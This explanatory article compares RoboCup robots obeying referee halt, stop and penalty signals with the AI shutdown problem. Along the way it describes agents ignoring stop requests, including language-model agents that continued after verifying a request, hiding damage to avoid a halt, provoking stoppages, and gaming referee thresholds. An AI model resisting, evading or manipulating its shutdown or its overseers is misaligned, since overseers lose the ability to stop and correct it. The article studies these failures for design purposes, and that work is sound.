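# Obeying a referee's stop signals while competing to win

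## What does it mean to obey a referee while trying to win?

Autonomous machines compete in football, motor racing, and board and video games. The referee in such a contest is an impartial person or program with authority over all the competitors, and can halt play, slow it down, punish a competitor or send one off. Engineers build the competitors to win, and the referee's signal may arrive when obeying it would most hurt a competitor's chance of winning.

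In the Small Size League of RoboCup, an international robotics competition, two teams of robots up to 18 centimetres wide chase an orange golf ball over a carpeted pitch 12 metres long and 9 wide. Each team runs its own software, and no human may give it information during play. In a hypothetical match, a blue robot has the ball three metres from an open goal. A kick at the league's speed limit of 6.5 metres per second would put the ball in the net in under half a second. Just then, a spectator steps onto the carpet and the referee orders a halt. Every robot must stop moving within a grace period of two seconds, the time it has to comply before a violation counts.

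### The parties and what they want

The agent is the software that chooses the blue robot's actions. It wants to score only in a loose sense. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) suggests reading such talk as shorthand for a system that acts as if it wanted something. Its builders want to win the match, but they also want intact robots and a safe hall, so they have reason to favour halts in general while regretting this one. The opponent wants the attack to fail, so it benefits from the halt even though it didn't request one. The referee must keep the match safe and fair and restart play promptly, regardless of the score. Members of two non-playing teams usually fill the impartial roles, so builders who object to a halt in one match may order one in another.

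Research on stopping AI systems often starts from an owner with an off switch. In Thornley's model, the people who press the button are the people the agent is meant to serve, and the agent shuts down permanently. In football, a halt pauses the match clock, and play later resumes from a different position. The robots must back away from the ball, and when neither team is at fault, the usual restart lets both sides go for it. Blue loses no playing time, but it does lose the open goal. The halt also binds a rival, which an off switch does not. The builders hold the switch in the owner's case, but here they want the robots to win, and for the next half second they would prefer that the signal didn't get through. A late shot should not count, because the ball is out of play once the match has stopped, but a slow response can still help the team win an argument about timing or get a better position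 for the restart.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that stopping is an institutional practice and not just a matter of having a switch, because someone has to decide who may stop what, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate an interruption or when operation may resume. A sports rulebook has to settle these matters before the first match, and it devotes as much space to resuming play as to stopping it.

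### The signals

A referee's signals fall into five classes, which differ in whom they bind and how they end.

| Signal | What it orders | Whom it binds in robot football | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Cease moving or acting at once | Every robot | The referee moves play to a slower state |
| Slow down | Stay under a speed limit and away from the ball | Every robot | Play restarts |
| Penalty | Bear a cost for breaking a rule, such as a free kick to the other side | The offending team | The team has borne the cost |
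| Removal | Leave the field | One robot of the punished team, or any robot that looks dangerous | After two minutes of play for a yellow card; never in that match for a red |
| Resume | Play on, sometimes with one side allowed at the ball first | Both teams | The next signal |

Removal is usually a penalty, but the referee must also remove a robot that poses a safety threat, even if its team has committed no foul. Resuming needs its own class because a robot that stays frozen after the restart has obeyed the halt but is now failing to play, while one that moves too early gains an advantage over a rival that waited.

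### Obeyed and enforced stops

In the Small Size League, an operator enters the referee's decision to halt play into a shared program, which broadcasts it over the network. Each team's software must then brake its own robots. This is an obeyed stop, because the agent's own software carries it out and could have done otherwise. An enforced stop comes from outside that software, as when an official cuts the power to the motors or somebody lifts the robot off the carpet.

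A robot that obeys a stop signal and a robot that is switched off both end up stationary, but only the obeyed stop is evidence of obedience. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero has no information that people could shut it down and no means of preventing them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. Shutting it down therefore reveals nothing about its disposition. When an agent can interfere with its own off switch, the outcome also depends on the agent's preferences.

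*Human Control* (2023) includes this gap in a formal model. The model is a causal chain with five links: an early decision by the agent, the human's request, the agent's decision in reply, whether the system actually shuts down, and the benefit or harm to the human. The reply and the shutdown are separate links because an agent may decide to stop but be unable to, for instance if it earlier created subordinate programs that do not take instructions. The same can happen on the pitch when a team's software orders a robot to brake but the robot's radio link has dropped.

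### Three ways to fail

The same chain helps to locate the failures. An agent can fail in its reply by ignoring the signal, as when the blue robot receives the halt and shoots. AI agents built on language models sometimes ignore stop requests too. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded software tasks and found non-compliance of 0.8 to 3.6 percent across three settings. Some agents carried on after verifying that the request was genuine.

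An agent can also act to prevent a stop request before one is made. For example, a robot with a loose cover might keep its damaged side turned away from the referee. A definition of this failure has to exclude clean play, which also makes halts less likely and which every referee wants. Clean play removes the reason for a halt, while hiding the damage only prevents the signal. Thornley's model isolates this kind of concealment by considering actions that change the probability of a button press but not what happens once the button is pressed or left unpressed.

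An agent may also seek the halt because it helps, as when a defender about to concede provokes a stoppage to break up the attack. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that seeks its own shutdown as fairly safe but not very useful, since it shuts down instead of working. In a match, however, such an agent can be very useful to its team, because the halt also stops the other side. The RoboCup rules discourage this. A team may request an emergency stop, for example after a software crash, but the stop takes effect only after ten seconds or at the next stoppage, whichever comes first. The team receives a yellow card and must take a timeout at once. The opponent restarts with a free kick unless the ball had already gone out or a foul had stopped play.

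### How an agent learns to play

Much of the research on these failures concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error guided by a numerical score. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* reduces the task to three signals that pass between an agent and its environment. The state is the information the agent has at each step, which here is the positions of the ball and the robots and whether a halt is in force. The action is what the agent chooses to do, such as shoot, pass or brake. The reward is a number the agent receives one step later, such as 1 for a goal and 0 for anything else.

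Everything the agent cannot change at will is part of the environment, including the referee, the computation of the reward and usually even the robot's motors. An enforced stop therefore changes the environment, so the agent still selects "shoot" but nothing happens. An agent that obeys the stop selects "brake" instead.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation; formally, it assigns a probability to every action in every state. The agent's aim is a policy with a high expected return, the total reward it collects, with later rewards usually counted for less:

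G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward at the next step and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a goal at the next step is worth 1, and a goal ten steps after that is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Suppose blue is almost certain to score in the open goal if it plays on, but has a one in five chance of scoring straight after a ten-step halt. The halt then cuts the expected return from that attack from about 1 to 0.07, or to 0.2 if the designers freeze the step count along with the match clock. Either way, a reward for goals alone does not favour braking. The designers have to add something, such as a negative reward for moving during a halt, or get blue to obey in some other way.

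Football also has an opponent. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Littman studied a toy version with two players on a four-by-five grid. At each turn, both players choose to move one square or stand still. A goal is worth one point, and the discount rate is 0.9. One player tries to maximise a single reward function and the other tries to minimise it, so the game is zero-sum. Any halt that reduces one side's prospects therefore improves the other's by the same amount, so even an impartial referee can rarely call a halt that is neutral in effect.

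Opponents can also adapt to a player's habits. Littman stopped four trained players from learning further, then trained a challenger to beat each one. Two of the four had learned by ordinary Q-learning, which settles on one fixed action per state, and they won none of their games. The other two, whose training accounted for the reply that would hurt them most, won 35.0 and 37.5 percent. A rival could presumably also exploit a fixed habit around halts, such as always braking at the last permitted moment.

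Littman also interprets the discount rate as the probability that the game will be allowed to continue after the current move. To match this, test games against a random opponent had a one in ten chance of ending in a draw at every step. No move made this kind of stoppage more or less likely. A referee, by contrast, responds to what happens on the field, so an agent can learn which moves tend to bring a halt.

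What it learns depends partly on the method. Suppose that halts often break up blue's attacks during training. Each is an interruption, an outside intervention that replaces the action the agent would have taken. On-policy learning estimates the value of the behaviour actually carried out, braking included, so positions where halts are common come to look poor. Off-policy learning estimates the value of the best behaviour, whatever the robot actually did. Q-learning is off-policy. It scores an action by the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

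Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s is the state, a the action, r the reward, s′ the state that follows, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ possible there. The distinction matters for whether a learner is safely interruptible, meaning that despite interruptions in training it still learns the policy that would be best without them.

### The shutdown problem in a match

Nate Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem in 2015 as part of a broader question about machines that accept correction. Thornley defines it as the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when a person presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

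For a robot footballer, shutting down means braking within the grace period and staying put until the referee restarts play. The robot must then start again, which the original doesn't require because shutdown there is final.

The ban on preventing or causing the button press covers both the hidden damage and the provoked stoppage. Thornley proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. One condition is that the agent is indifferent to the tampering itself. In a zero-sum match, a team nearly always has a preference about the button, and that preference can flip whenever possession changes. A team that would lose from a halt while attacking may gain from one ten seconds later.

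In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) drops the ban on causing a shutdown because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage one. A robot shedding screws onto the carpet is a small-scale equivalent, and its team can legitimately request a halt through the emergency stop. But sport still needs some form of the ban, because a stop also affects the opponent. A workable version would forbid provoking a halt to gain an advantage but let teams request one openly, with a penalty.

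Competence means playing to win until the stop signal and again from the restart. A robot that never attacks, and so loses nothing by halting, may meet the other demands, but it is useless to its team. Thornley worries that if engineers can make agents obedient only by making them useless, developers may choose useful agents that are not obedient. A tournament makes that choice more tempting because cautious teams are eliminated early.

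A robot can obey the referee and still prefer to score. Thorstad describes a dog that picks up something foul on a walk and prefers to eat it if left alone, but prefers to drop it if told to. Engineers could similarly aim for a robot that prefers to shoot while play is on and to brake once the referee has called a halt. Thorstad expects this to work in AI systems partly because a request carries information. A person who asks a machine to stop has probably seen something going wrong, so a machine that takes this into account will expect worse results from carrying on. This reason is weaker in sport, because a halt to recalibrate the cameras is no evidence about whether the blue robot's shot would have gone in. The robot's reason to brake then has to come from the rule or from the penalty for breaking it.

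## How are robot players told to stop, and what happens if they do not?

RoboCup's Small Size League issues stop signals and penalties largely through software. Programs called automatic referees monitor each match and report offences. A shared program called the game controller tracks the state of play and broadcasts the referee's decisions. Human officials supervise the match and can overrule the automatic referees.

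### From the offence to the restart

Suppose a blue robot dribbles the ball for 1.2 metres and then passes it upfield. This is a foul, because RoboCup Small Size League rules limit a dribble to one metre, measured in a straight line from where the dribble began. In division A, the tier for advanced teams, the stoppage then runs as follows.

1. An automatic referee detects the long dribble and reports it to the game controller. Every match needs at least one automatic referee. If several are running, the league can apply a majority vote, so that one faulty program cannot stop play by itself.
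2. The game controller adds one to blue's foul count and broadcasts the command "stop" over the network. The robots of both teams must slow down and keep away from the ball.
3. The ball has to go back to where it was when the foul began. Yellow will take the free kick, so yellow's robots must put the ball there themselves. They have 30 seconds to bring it to rest within 0.15 metres of the right spot. Blue's robots must stay at least half a metre from the line between the ball and its destination.
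4. Once the ball is in place, the game controller broadcasts the free kick. Yellow's robots may now approach the ball, while blue's must still keep half a metre away.
5. Play resumes when the ball has moved five centimetres. If yellow has not kicked within five seconds, play resumes anyway, under the restart rules that RoboCup sets for the league, and blue may go for the ball too.

If yellow fails to place the ball for its free kick, the kick passes to blue. If blue also fails, the referee places the ball by hand and yellow takes the kick. A team that cannot carry out the referee's instructions during a stoppage can therefore lose the advantage the stoppage gave it.

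The human referee may override any decision by an automatic referee, and teams can contest a call with a challenge flag. The referee may also correct their own mistaken decisions, but only until play restarts.

The league divides the refereeing roughly by what software can measure. Automatic referees have to detect balls that leave the field, long dribbles, kicks above the speed limit, collisions, and robots that drive too fast during a stop. The game controller handles timing and counting. In division A, for example, it stops play after five seconds without progress. The human referee calls pushing, deliberate ball-holding and unsporting behaviour. When an automatic referee reports a possible goal, play halts and the human referee decides whether to award it.

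Anyone who offers the RoboCup Small Size League a new automatic referee must publish its source code and announce it at least three months before the competition. The technical committee then decides whether to use it. Teams can use the code to check in advance how the program will judge them, but they could also use it to tune their robots to the program's exact thresholds. According to the history in the league's *Rules*, the league first allowed an autonomous referee in 2007 and made automatic refereeing compulsory in 2018.

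### Halt and stop

Two commands restrain both teams at once.

| Command | Movement | Ball | Time to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | None | No robot may manipulate it | 2 seconds to brake |
| Stop | Slower than 1.5 metres per second | Every robot must stay at least 0.5 metres away and may not manipulate it | 2 seconds to slow down |

Manipulating the ball means shooting or dribbling, so an accidental bounce off a robot's hull does not count. During a stop command, robots must slow down but may keep driving, since they need to take up positions for the restart.

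These figures appear to be unchanged for 2026. The league's summary of changes from the 2025 rules includes hull colours, robot height and the renaming of the emergency stop to "forced timeout", but no change to the halt, the stop, the grace periods or the cards. The league introduced the speed limit during a stop in 2014, at 1 metre per second, and raised it to 1.5 a year later.

The stop command is routine and follows every foul that interrupts play and every ball that leaves the field. People may reach onto the carpet during a stop to place the ball, and the speed limit is meant to protect them. The halt is for emergencies such as a robot out of control, for recalibrating the cameras and for replacing robots. As a rule of thumb, the referee should also call a halt whenever anyone other than the referees enters the field, and may call one at any other time. A stop always follows a halt.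 The game controller waits up to ten seconds after a halt for the teams to prepare, or less if the robots are ready sooner.

A rule change for 2026 extended the stop command to robots that are not playing. Steerneman, of the league's technical committee, announced a wider strip behind the goals in division A where spare robots may wait and move about during play. These robots do not count towards the team's limit on the field, but they must keep their distance from the ball during a stop or a free kick. The league updated the game controller and one of the automatic referees to match, as rule changes often require.

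### Why visible effort is enough

A robot controls its own speed, but its distance from the ball also depends on where the ball is going. The ball may still be rolling fast when the stop command arrives, and the robot may not drive fast enough to get away from it.

Suppose that a robot has slowed to 1.5 metres per second and the ball rolls straight at it at 5 metres per second. The robot's centre has to stay 0.59 metres from the ball, which is the required half metre plus the robot's radius of 0.09. If the ball does not slow down, the widest gap the robot can keep, even by choosing the best direction of escape, is its starting distance multiplied by the ratio of the two speeds:

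widest gap = starting distance × 1.5 / 5

To stay 0.59 metres clear of the ball, the robot must start almost two metres away. A robot that starts closer will come too near the ball, whatever its software does.

The league accepts a breach of the distance rule if the referee can see that the robots are trying their best to respect it. Being too close during a stop brings no automatic sanction, but the referee may show a yellow card for unsporting behaviour if a team does not respect the distance. The referee judges whether robots are trying by their visible movement, such as driving away from the ball's path, and does not have to work out what the program was meant to do. This leniency means that a team could make a slow retreat look like an honest one, and only the referee's observation could catch it.

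The speed limit needs no such allowance because a robot can always brake. Automatic referees can therefore measure a robot's speed and report a foul regardless of why it was going too fast.

Enforcing a halt, the league's most urgent command, relies more on the human referee's judgement than enforcing a stop does. The league lists driving too fast during a stop as a foul, but neither its list of fouls nor its table of match events covers a robot that keeps moving after a halt. Where the rules are not explicit, the referee usually gives a warning the first time and penalises a repeat as unsporting behaviour. A robot that looks dangerous must leave the field, and crashing into an opponent is a foul at all times. But if a blue striker shot at an open goal after the halt and hit nobody, its team might get only a warning the first time.

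### Fouls and cards

The game controller keeps one foul count for each team, covering all its robots and all types of foul. The team gets a yellow card for every third foul. The referee can also show a yellow or red card immediately for a severe or repeated foul.

Only some fouls stop play. A long dribble does, and it gives the other side a free kick. A crash or an overly fast kick adds to the foul count while play goes on. A goal does not stand if the scoring team committed a foul of this second kind in the two seconds before it. Other fouls can happen only while the ball is out of play, including most of the ways to disobey a stop.

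A violation that continues can count as another foul. For fouls committed while the ball is out of play, this can happen every two seconds. Suppose a blue robot breaks down 30 centimetres from the ball as the yellow team prepares a free kick. The automatic referee reports a foul at once, another after two seconds and a third after four, so a blue team with no earlier fouls could have a yellow card in about four seconds. Each foul also restarts the yellow team's time limit for taking the kick.

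The league limits this counting where penalizing every repeat would be too harsh. Driving too fast during a stop counts only once per robot in each stoppage. A robot that gets in the way while the other team places the ball adds only one foul to its team's count for that placement, but the other team gets ten more seconds each time the robot interferes.

Disobeying a stop can also lead to a halt. During a stop or a free kick, robots must keep at least 0.2 metres from the opponents' defence area, the rectangle in front of the goal, and have two seconds to move away. A team's first foul of this kind adds to its foul count and restarts the two seconds. After a second foul, the game controller halts the match.

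After a yellow card, a team plays with one robot fewer for two minutes, which is two-fifths of a half. Since 2021, a card alone has not stopped play. If the ball is in play, the team has ten seconds to get a robot off, and the opponents can extend that time if they would rather play on. The team's software drives a robot to the edge of the field near the halfway line, where the robot handler, the only team member who may remove robots, picks it up. If that doesn't happen in time, the referee stops the game and the handler goes onto the field to fetch a robot.

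The card is therefore first an order for the team's software to obey. If necessary, a member of the penalised team then lifts the robot away. Missing the ten-second limit currently brings no further penalty, although the team cannot score while it has too many robots on the field. The league has said it will start penalising this with a free kick for the opponents, with the ball 1.5 metres from the offending team's defence area.

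A team that receives a yellow card while two earlier ones are still running gets a red card instead, which lasts for the rest of the match. Nine fouls in quick succession would therefore leave it three robots short. If a team cannot field a single robot that satisfies the rules, the referee can force it to forfeit and lose 10–0 immediately. Serious unsporting behaviour can also lead to a forfeit, or to disqualification from the whole tournament, but the referee needs the agreement of the league's technical and organising committees for either.

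### Humanoid football

Humanoid robot leagues put each robot into a named state that determines which parts of its body it may move. A speed limit and a minimum distance from the ball would not cover everything a referee may need to restrict, because these robots walk, fall over and use their arms.

The RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League, which merged the Humanoid League and the Standard Platform League, held its first tournament in Incheon, South Korea, in summer 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026* that two German teams, B-Human and HTWK Robots, played the first humanoid match there with eleven robots a side.

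Mellmann (2026) announced a preliminary version of the merged league's rules in February, in *RoboCup 2026 HSL Rules*. The RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League had already decided, in its *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026), that robots would listen for the referee's whistle to start play and that a wireless signal would follow ten seconds later. The details below come from the RoboCup Technical Committee's *RoboCup Standard Platform League (NAO) Rule Book* (2024), a draft of the 2025 rules for one of the two older leagues, and the merged league may have changed some of them.

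All teams in the Standard Platform League used the same robot, the NAO, and could not modify its hardware, so they competed mainly through their programs. The main states in a match were these:

| State | What the robot may do | Chest light |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Move freely, while team members still have access to it | Off |
| Standby | Stand up and move its head, but nothing else | Cyan |
| Ready | Walk to its starting position, for up to 45 seconds before a kick-off | Blue |
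| Set | Move its head and arms or get up after a fall, but not walk | Yellow |
| Playing | Play football | Green |
| Penalized | Get up after a fall, but nothing else | Red |
| Finished | The half is over | Off |

An official sets the robots' states by wireless, using a program also called the GameController. Each team has to write the code that receives and responds to the signals, and each robot has to show its state with a light on its chest. The light helps the referee tell why a robot has kept walking after a penalty. If the light is still green, the robot has probably missed the signal. If it is red, the signal has arrived but the code that controls the robot's legs has failed to act on it.

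When a robot commits an offence, the head referee calls out the offence and the robot's shirt colour and number, and the operator sends the penalty signal. The robot must then freeze, without even turning its head, though it may stand up if it has fallen. An assistant referee carries it off and puts it down about half a metre outside the touchline, facing the pitch. The standard penalty starts at 45 seconds and grows by ten seconds with each offence by the team, apart from a few exempt kinds, so a fourth offence brings a 75-second penalty. When the time is up, the operator cancels the penalty and the robot walks back into play unaided.

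Under this penalty, the robot's software must freeze it, but the assistant carries it away whether or not it freezes. Freezing still helps, because a motionless robot is easier to pick up.

After the referee makes a call, the assistant needs a short time to reach the robot, and the robot could use that time to shoot. The league therefore applies the decision from the whistle, or from the first word of the call if there is no whistle. If a robot holds the ball for too long and then scores before anyone can remove the robot, the goal does not count and the ball goes back to where the offence took place.

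### Moving too early

A robot can also gain an advantage by starting before its rivals. If a robot begins to walk in the set state, when all the robots are waiting for kick-off, it must stay frozen on the spot for the first 15 seconds of play. If it has moved far, the referees put it back. This penalty does not make the team's later penalties longer.

Moving early in standby carries a much heavier penalty. If one robot leaves before the referee gives the signal, its whole team must stay frozen until the delayed wireless signal arrives, up to 45 seconds later in the top competition. The referee also waits a random 10 to 120 seconds before giving the signal, so a team cannot reliably get ahead by programming its robots to leave at a fixed moment.

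A robot that starts because it heard a whistle from a neighbouring pitch receives the same penalty as one that starts for no reason. This is stricter than the Small Size League's approach to ball distance. The difference makes sense because a robot in the set state can always comply by keeping its legs still, while a robot in the path of a fast ball may be unable to comply.

The humanoid rules are also lenient when compliance takes time. At a free kick, defenders must move at least 0.75 metres away from the ball, with ten seconds as the guideline, but the referee should ignore exact distances and punish only clear violations. Robots making a reasonable effort to return after a standard penalty are not penalised for being in an illegal position at kick-off.

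The league treats a robot that stops reacting to the GameController as faulty. If the robot doesn't react to the next signal, such as a penalty or a change of state, the officials remove it and the match continues without it. If at least two robots on each team have connection problems, the head referee should call a timeout, because the network is then a more likely cause than the robots. The league treats a robot that ignores signals the same as one that never receives them. This is probably sensible for safety, because neither will stop when the referee needs it to.

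### Deliberate ramming

The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing use cards for a different kind of misconduct. In the Beijing News article *机器人运动会探营｜世界杯后，轮到机器人在绿茵场上“较劲”了*, 韦 (2026) reported the football rules ahead of the second edition, scheduled for 22 to 26 August 2026. A robot that deliberately rams an opponent or blocks its camera can receive a yellow card or be sent off, depending on how serious the act is. A team loses the match outright if it uses a program to interfere maliciously or if a person intervenes in how a robot runs.

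Ramming is more serious here because robots in the larger class can be 190 centimetres tall and weigh 80 kilograms. Collisions were common at the first games, but Chen Meiru, a refereeing official for the football event, expected fewer pile-ups in 2026 because the robots and their algorithms had improved.

The word "deliberately" is difficult to apply to a program, so the Small Size League defines a crash by speed. When robots from opposing teams collide, the automatic referee calculates how fast they were closing along the line between them. Above 1.5 metres per second, the faster robot commits a foul, or both do if their speeds differ by less than 0.3 metres per second. A robot that drives head-on into a stationary opponent at 2 metres per second therefore commits a foul. If it hits the opponent at the same speed but at 60 degrees to the line between them, the closing speed is only 1 metre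 per second and there is no foul. The Standard Platform League judges contact mainly by whether it was forceful enough to destabilise the other robot.

A test based on speed or force gives teams a reason to prevent accidents, but it can't separate a robot that walks badly from one programmed to knock opponents over. The Beijing rule does try to distinguish the two, though a referee on the touchline would have to infer the difference from the robot's movements. Officials there may inspect robots' operating data and logs before, during and after a match. 韦 describes this power as a way to detect hidden human control, but the same records might help to show whether a robot had steered towards an opponent or lost its balance.

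### Who makes the robots comply

Both RoboCup leagues rely on the teams' own programs to obey the referee's commands, so before a Small Size match the referee checks that both teams are receiving them. This confirms that a halt command will reach the teams, but whether their robots stop in response may not be tested until the match is under way.

B-Human's *Change Log 2026* (2026) shows how a team can build a rule into its software. After a free kick, the robot that took it may not touch the ball again until another robot has done so. B-Human added a large time penalty to the kicker in the calculation that decides which robot goes for the ball, so a teammate takes over for the next few seconds. This penalty is part of the team's own planning, not one given by the referee. In the same release, B-Human replaced all the robots' motions, including walking and kicking, with policies trained by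 reinforcement learning, but the team itself added the rule about who may kick next. For practice, B-Human also has a wireless button that can halt its robots.

The sanctions suit this arrangement because they fall on the team. In the Small Size League, three fouls can earn a team a yellow card even if three different robots commit them, and the robot that leaves the field need not be one of those three. A team can also lose a robot for the rest of the match if its human members keep shouting at the referee after a warning. A program that does not learn during the match will not change its behaviour after a card, but its programmers can change the code in the next break or timeout.

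A referee observing from outside cannot tell why a robot complied. Suppose two robots stop 1.5 seconds after a halt signal. One is programmed to put the halt above everything else, while the other delayed braking to finish a useful manoeuvre. Both met the two-second limit, so the referee has no grounds to treat them differently.

Organisers can also take over part of the job of stopping robots. RoboCupJunior, the branch of RoboCup for school students, has required a communications module at its world championships since 2025 so that referees can control the robots.

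## How does a robot know that a signal really came from the referee?

A robot can obey a halt only if the signal reaches it and its software recognises it as the referee's. The Small Size League sends its orders over a network, but in the Standard Platform League a human referee gave some of the signals by whistle and gesture. The robots in that league have to pick these out from everything else they hear and see in a crowded hall.

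### The 2015 whistle rule

From 2015, a human referee's whistle started the Standard Platform League's finals. The organisers kept the network message that had previously started matches, but delayed it by 15 seconds. A team whose robots recognised the whistle could therefore play for 15 seconds against opponents still waiting in their starting positions. Even at an assumed walking speed of 20 centimetres per second, a robot covers three metres in that time.

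The whistle was mainly a start signal, so a robot that missed it only started late. A robot could also start too early by responding to a whistle from a neighbouring pitch. RoboCup's *SPL Rules 2025* (2025) makes the penalty for this as long as the delay for missing the whistle, so both robots get going at about the same time.

By 2025, some whistles also signalled stoppages. Referees blew the whistle to start play, signal a goal and end a half, and they used two gestures as well.

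| Referee's signal | Meaning | Network message |
|---|---|---|
| Both hands above the head | Walk to the starting positions | 45 seconds later in the top competition, 35 in the second |
| Whistle at a kick-off or penalty kick | Play | 15 seconds later |
| Whistle after a goal | Play has stopped; line up for a kick-off | 15 seconds later |
| One arm out to the side (top competition only) | Which team takes the free kick | Announces the free kick but not the team |

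None of these is an emergency halt. Gestures have also accompanied stoppages, but as part of a side contest. B-Human's *In-Game Visual Referee Challenge* describes how, in the preliminary rounds in 2023, referees made a gesture after the whistle for a kick-off, a goal or the end of a half, and the robots had to identify it.

In the RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's 2026 rules, the whistle only starts play, at kick-offs, penalty kicks and drop-balls (restarts that favour neither team). The league left gestures out of the main rules, so robots again receive orders to stop over the network.

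### How detectors work

A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times per second. A calculation called the Fourier transform converts a short stretch of these measurements into a spectrum, which lists how strong the sound is at each frequency. Crowd noise spreads over many frequencies, while a whistle concentrates its energy in a few, which produces a peak in the spectrum. The simplest detectors check for a high peak in a whistle's frequency range.

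Newer detectors pass the spectrum to a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples which patterns are whistles. Vermaas (2022), in *RoboCup The Visual Referee Challenge*, cut recordings into 50-millisecond pieces and trained a small network to score each piece from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as a whistle. It classified about 96 percent of the pieces correctly. Vermaas had to balance the data first, because 82 minutes of recordings contained only 51 whistles of about a second each. On the raw recordings, a detector that never reported a whistle would have been right about 99 percent of the time.

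Live detection is harder. Vermaas cites an earlier project whose live accuracy ranged from 60 to 90 percent, depending on the whistle. Referees may use any normal sports whistle, so a team can't be sure what sound to expect. In 2015, B-Human trained its detector on one exact whistle sound so that its robots would ignore whistles from neighbouring pitches. Computer&Automation, a German trade magazine, reported that the whistles in the matches did not always sound the same, and B-Human's robots missed some. Teams with more tolerant detectors missed fewer whistles, but their robots sometimes reacted when they shouldn't have.

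*Real-Time Multimodal Signal Processing for HRI in RoboCup* (Ansalone, Maiorana and colleagues, 2024) describes whistle and gesture detectors that run on a NAO robot. The whistle detector analyses about 23 milliseconds of sound at a time, which takes 0.8 milliseconds. The gesture detector crops the camera image to the area where the referee stands, locates the referee's joints and calculates the angles at the shoulders and elbows, which stay the same when the referee is further away. This takes 200 milliseconds, and a robot must recognise the pose in four consecutive images before it alerts its teammates.

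In the results below, precision is the share of reported signals that were real, and recall is the share of real signals that the detector reported.

| Detector and setting | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistle, test recordings | 98% | 79% | 90% |
| Whistle, matches, before kick-off | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whistle, matches, during play | 75% | 100% | 80% |
| Gesture, test images | 99% | 99% | 99% |
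| Gesture, matches | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The match results come from eight games, with 73 situations for the whistle and only 18 for the gesture. The figures for whistles during play can't all be right, since a detector with no false alarms cannot have an accuracy below its recall. Even so, the gap between kick-offs and play is large, and Ansalone and colleagues explain it plausibly. The whistle that stops play follows a goal, so it is usually harder to hear over the cheering crowd.

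The gesture detector did much worse in matches than on test images its developers had collected in a private setting. They also preferred missing a gesture to reacting to a false one, because a false reaction brings a penalty.

A change of hardware can also disrupt a detector. In 2026, B-Human switched from the NAO to new robots, including the Booster K1, whose microphones take 16,000 measurements per second. The team had trained its detector on sound with 22,000 measurements per second. If the software analyses the same number of measurements at a time, a whistle at 3 kilohertz appears where a 4.1-kilohertz sound appeared in the network's training data. B-Human therefore converts the spectrum to the old scale before passing it to the detector.

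### False alarms, votes and the pitch next door

Suppose a detector checks for a whistle ten times per second during ten minutes of play, and each check has a 0.01 percent chance of a false alarm. The expected number of false alarms is

10 × 600 × 0.0001 = 0.6

If a robot listens only during the ten seconds before a kick-off, it makes 100 checks, and the expected number of false detections falls to 0.01. A whistle that can stop play at any moment is therefore harder to handle than one that starts play, even with the same detector.

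Single checks can be much less reliable than this. The test results of Ansalone and colleagues imply that about 1.5 percent of the sound samples without a whistle set off the detector. At 43 samples per second, that would mean a false alarm roughly every second and a half. Their test recordings were probably noisier than an average match, because the researchers had removed many stretches with only silence or the sound of walking. Still, a detector needs more than one check before it reports a whistle. Vermaas required eight of the last ten pieces of sound to test positive, which adds a delay of at least 0.4 seconds.

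Teammates can also vote. Suppose that at least three of five robots must agree, and their errors are independent. If each robot has the same 0.01 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of a false alarm in any one check drops to about one in 100 billion. Voting also reduces misses if each robot detects more than half of real whistles. If each detects 80 percent, a majority will detect 94 percent.

A majority vote doesn't filter out a whistle from the next pitch, because it is a real whistle and all five robots may hear it. If each robot detects it 90 percent of the time, the majority reacts to it 99 percent of the time, so the vote makes the mistake more likely than with a single robot. The robots need evidence of where the sound came from. In the open, a whistle 20 metres away arrives with a quarter of the sound pressure of one 5 metres away, though echoes in a hall make the difference less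 clear. Under the 2025 rules, the referee starts play from where the halfway line meets the touchline, with a whistle that is not too loud, which makes the task a little easier.

UNSW Australia, which won the league in 2015, used a majority vote among its robots. RoboCup (2015) lists no penalties against it for moving before the start, and 30 against three of the other nineteen teams. In 2017, RoboCup recorded 43 against one team, Nao Devils Dortmund, in seven games. RoboCup (2025) lists 34 for the whole league, 20 of them against two teams, though one game is missing. These penalties cover any early movement, so they don't show how many robots reacted to a false whistle, but they suggest that teams can largely fix the problem. The German team HULKs had 30 in ten games according to RoboCup (2024), and four in eight games a year later.

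### Missing a halt or stopping for nothing

How sure a robot should be before it reacts depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the signal is real, M the cost of missing a real signal and F the cost of reacting to a false one. Reacting has the lower expected cost when

p > F / (F + M)

A robot loses about 15 seconds at a kick-off if it makes a false start or misses the whistle, so it should start if the whistle is more likely real than not. Robots should be more certain before they react to a goal whistle, because if it is false, they walk back to their own half while the opponents play on with the ball. If they miss a real one, they lose at most 15 seconds of preparation for the kick-off.

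For an emergency halt, by contrast, missing a real signal is worse than stopping for a false one, because the robot may run into a person. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false halt, the robot should stop whenever the signal has more than a 1 percent chance of being real. A team that reused its kick-off detector for halts without changing the threshold would therefore have robots that are far too slow to stop.

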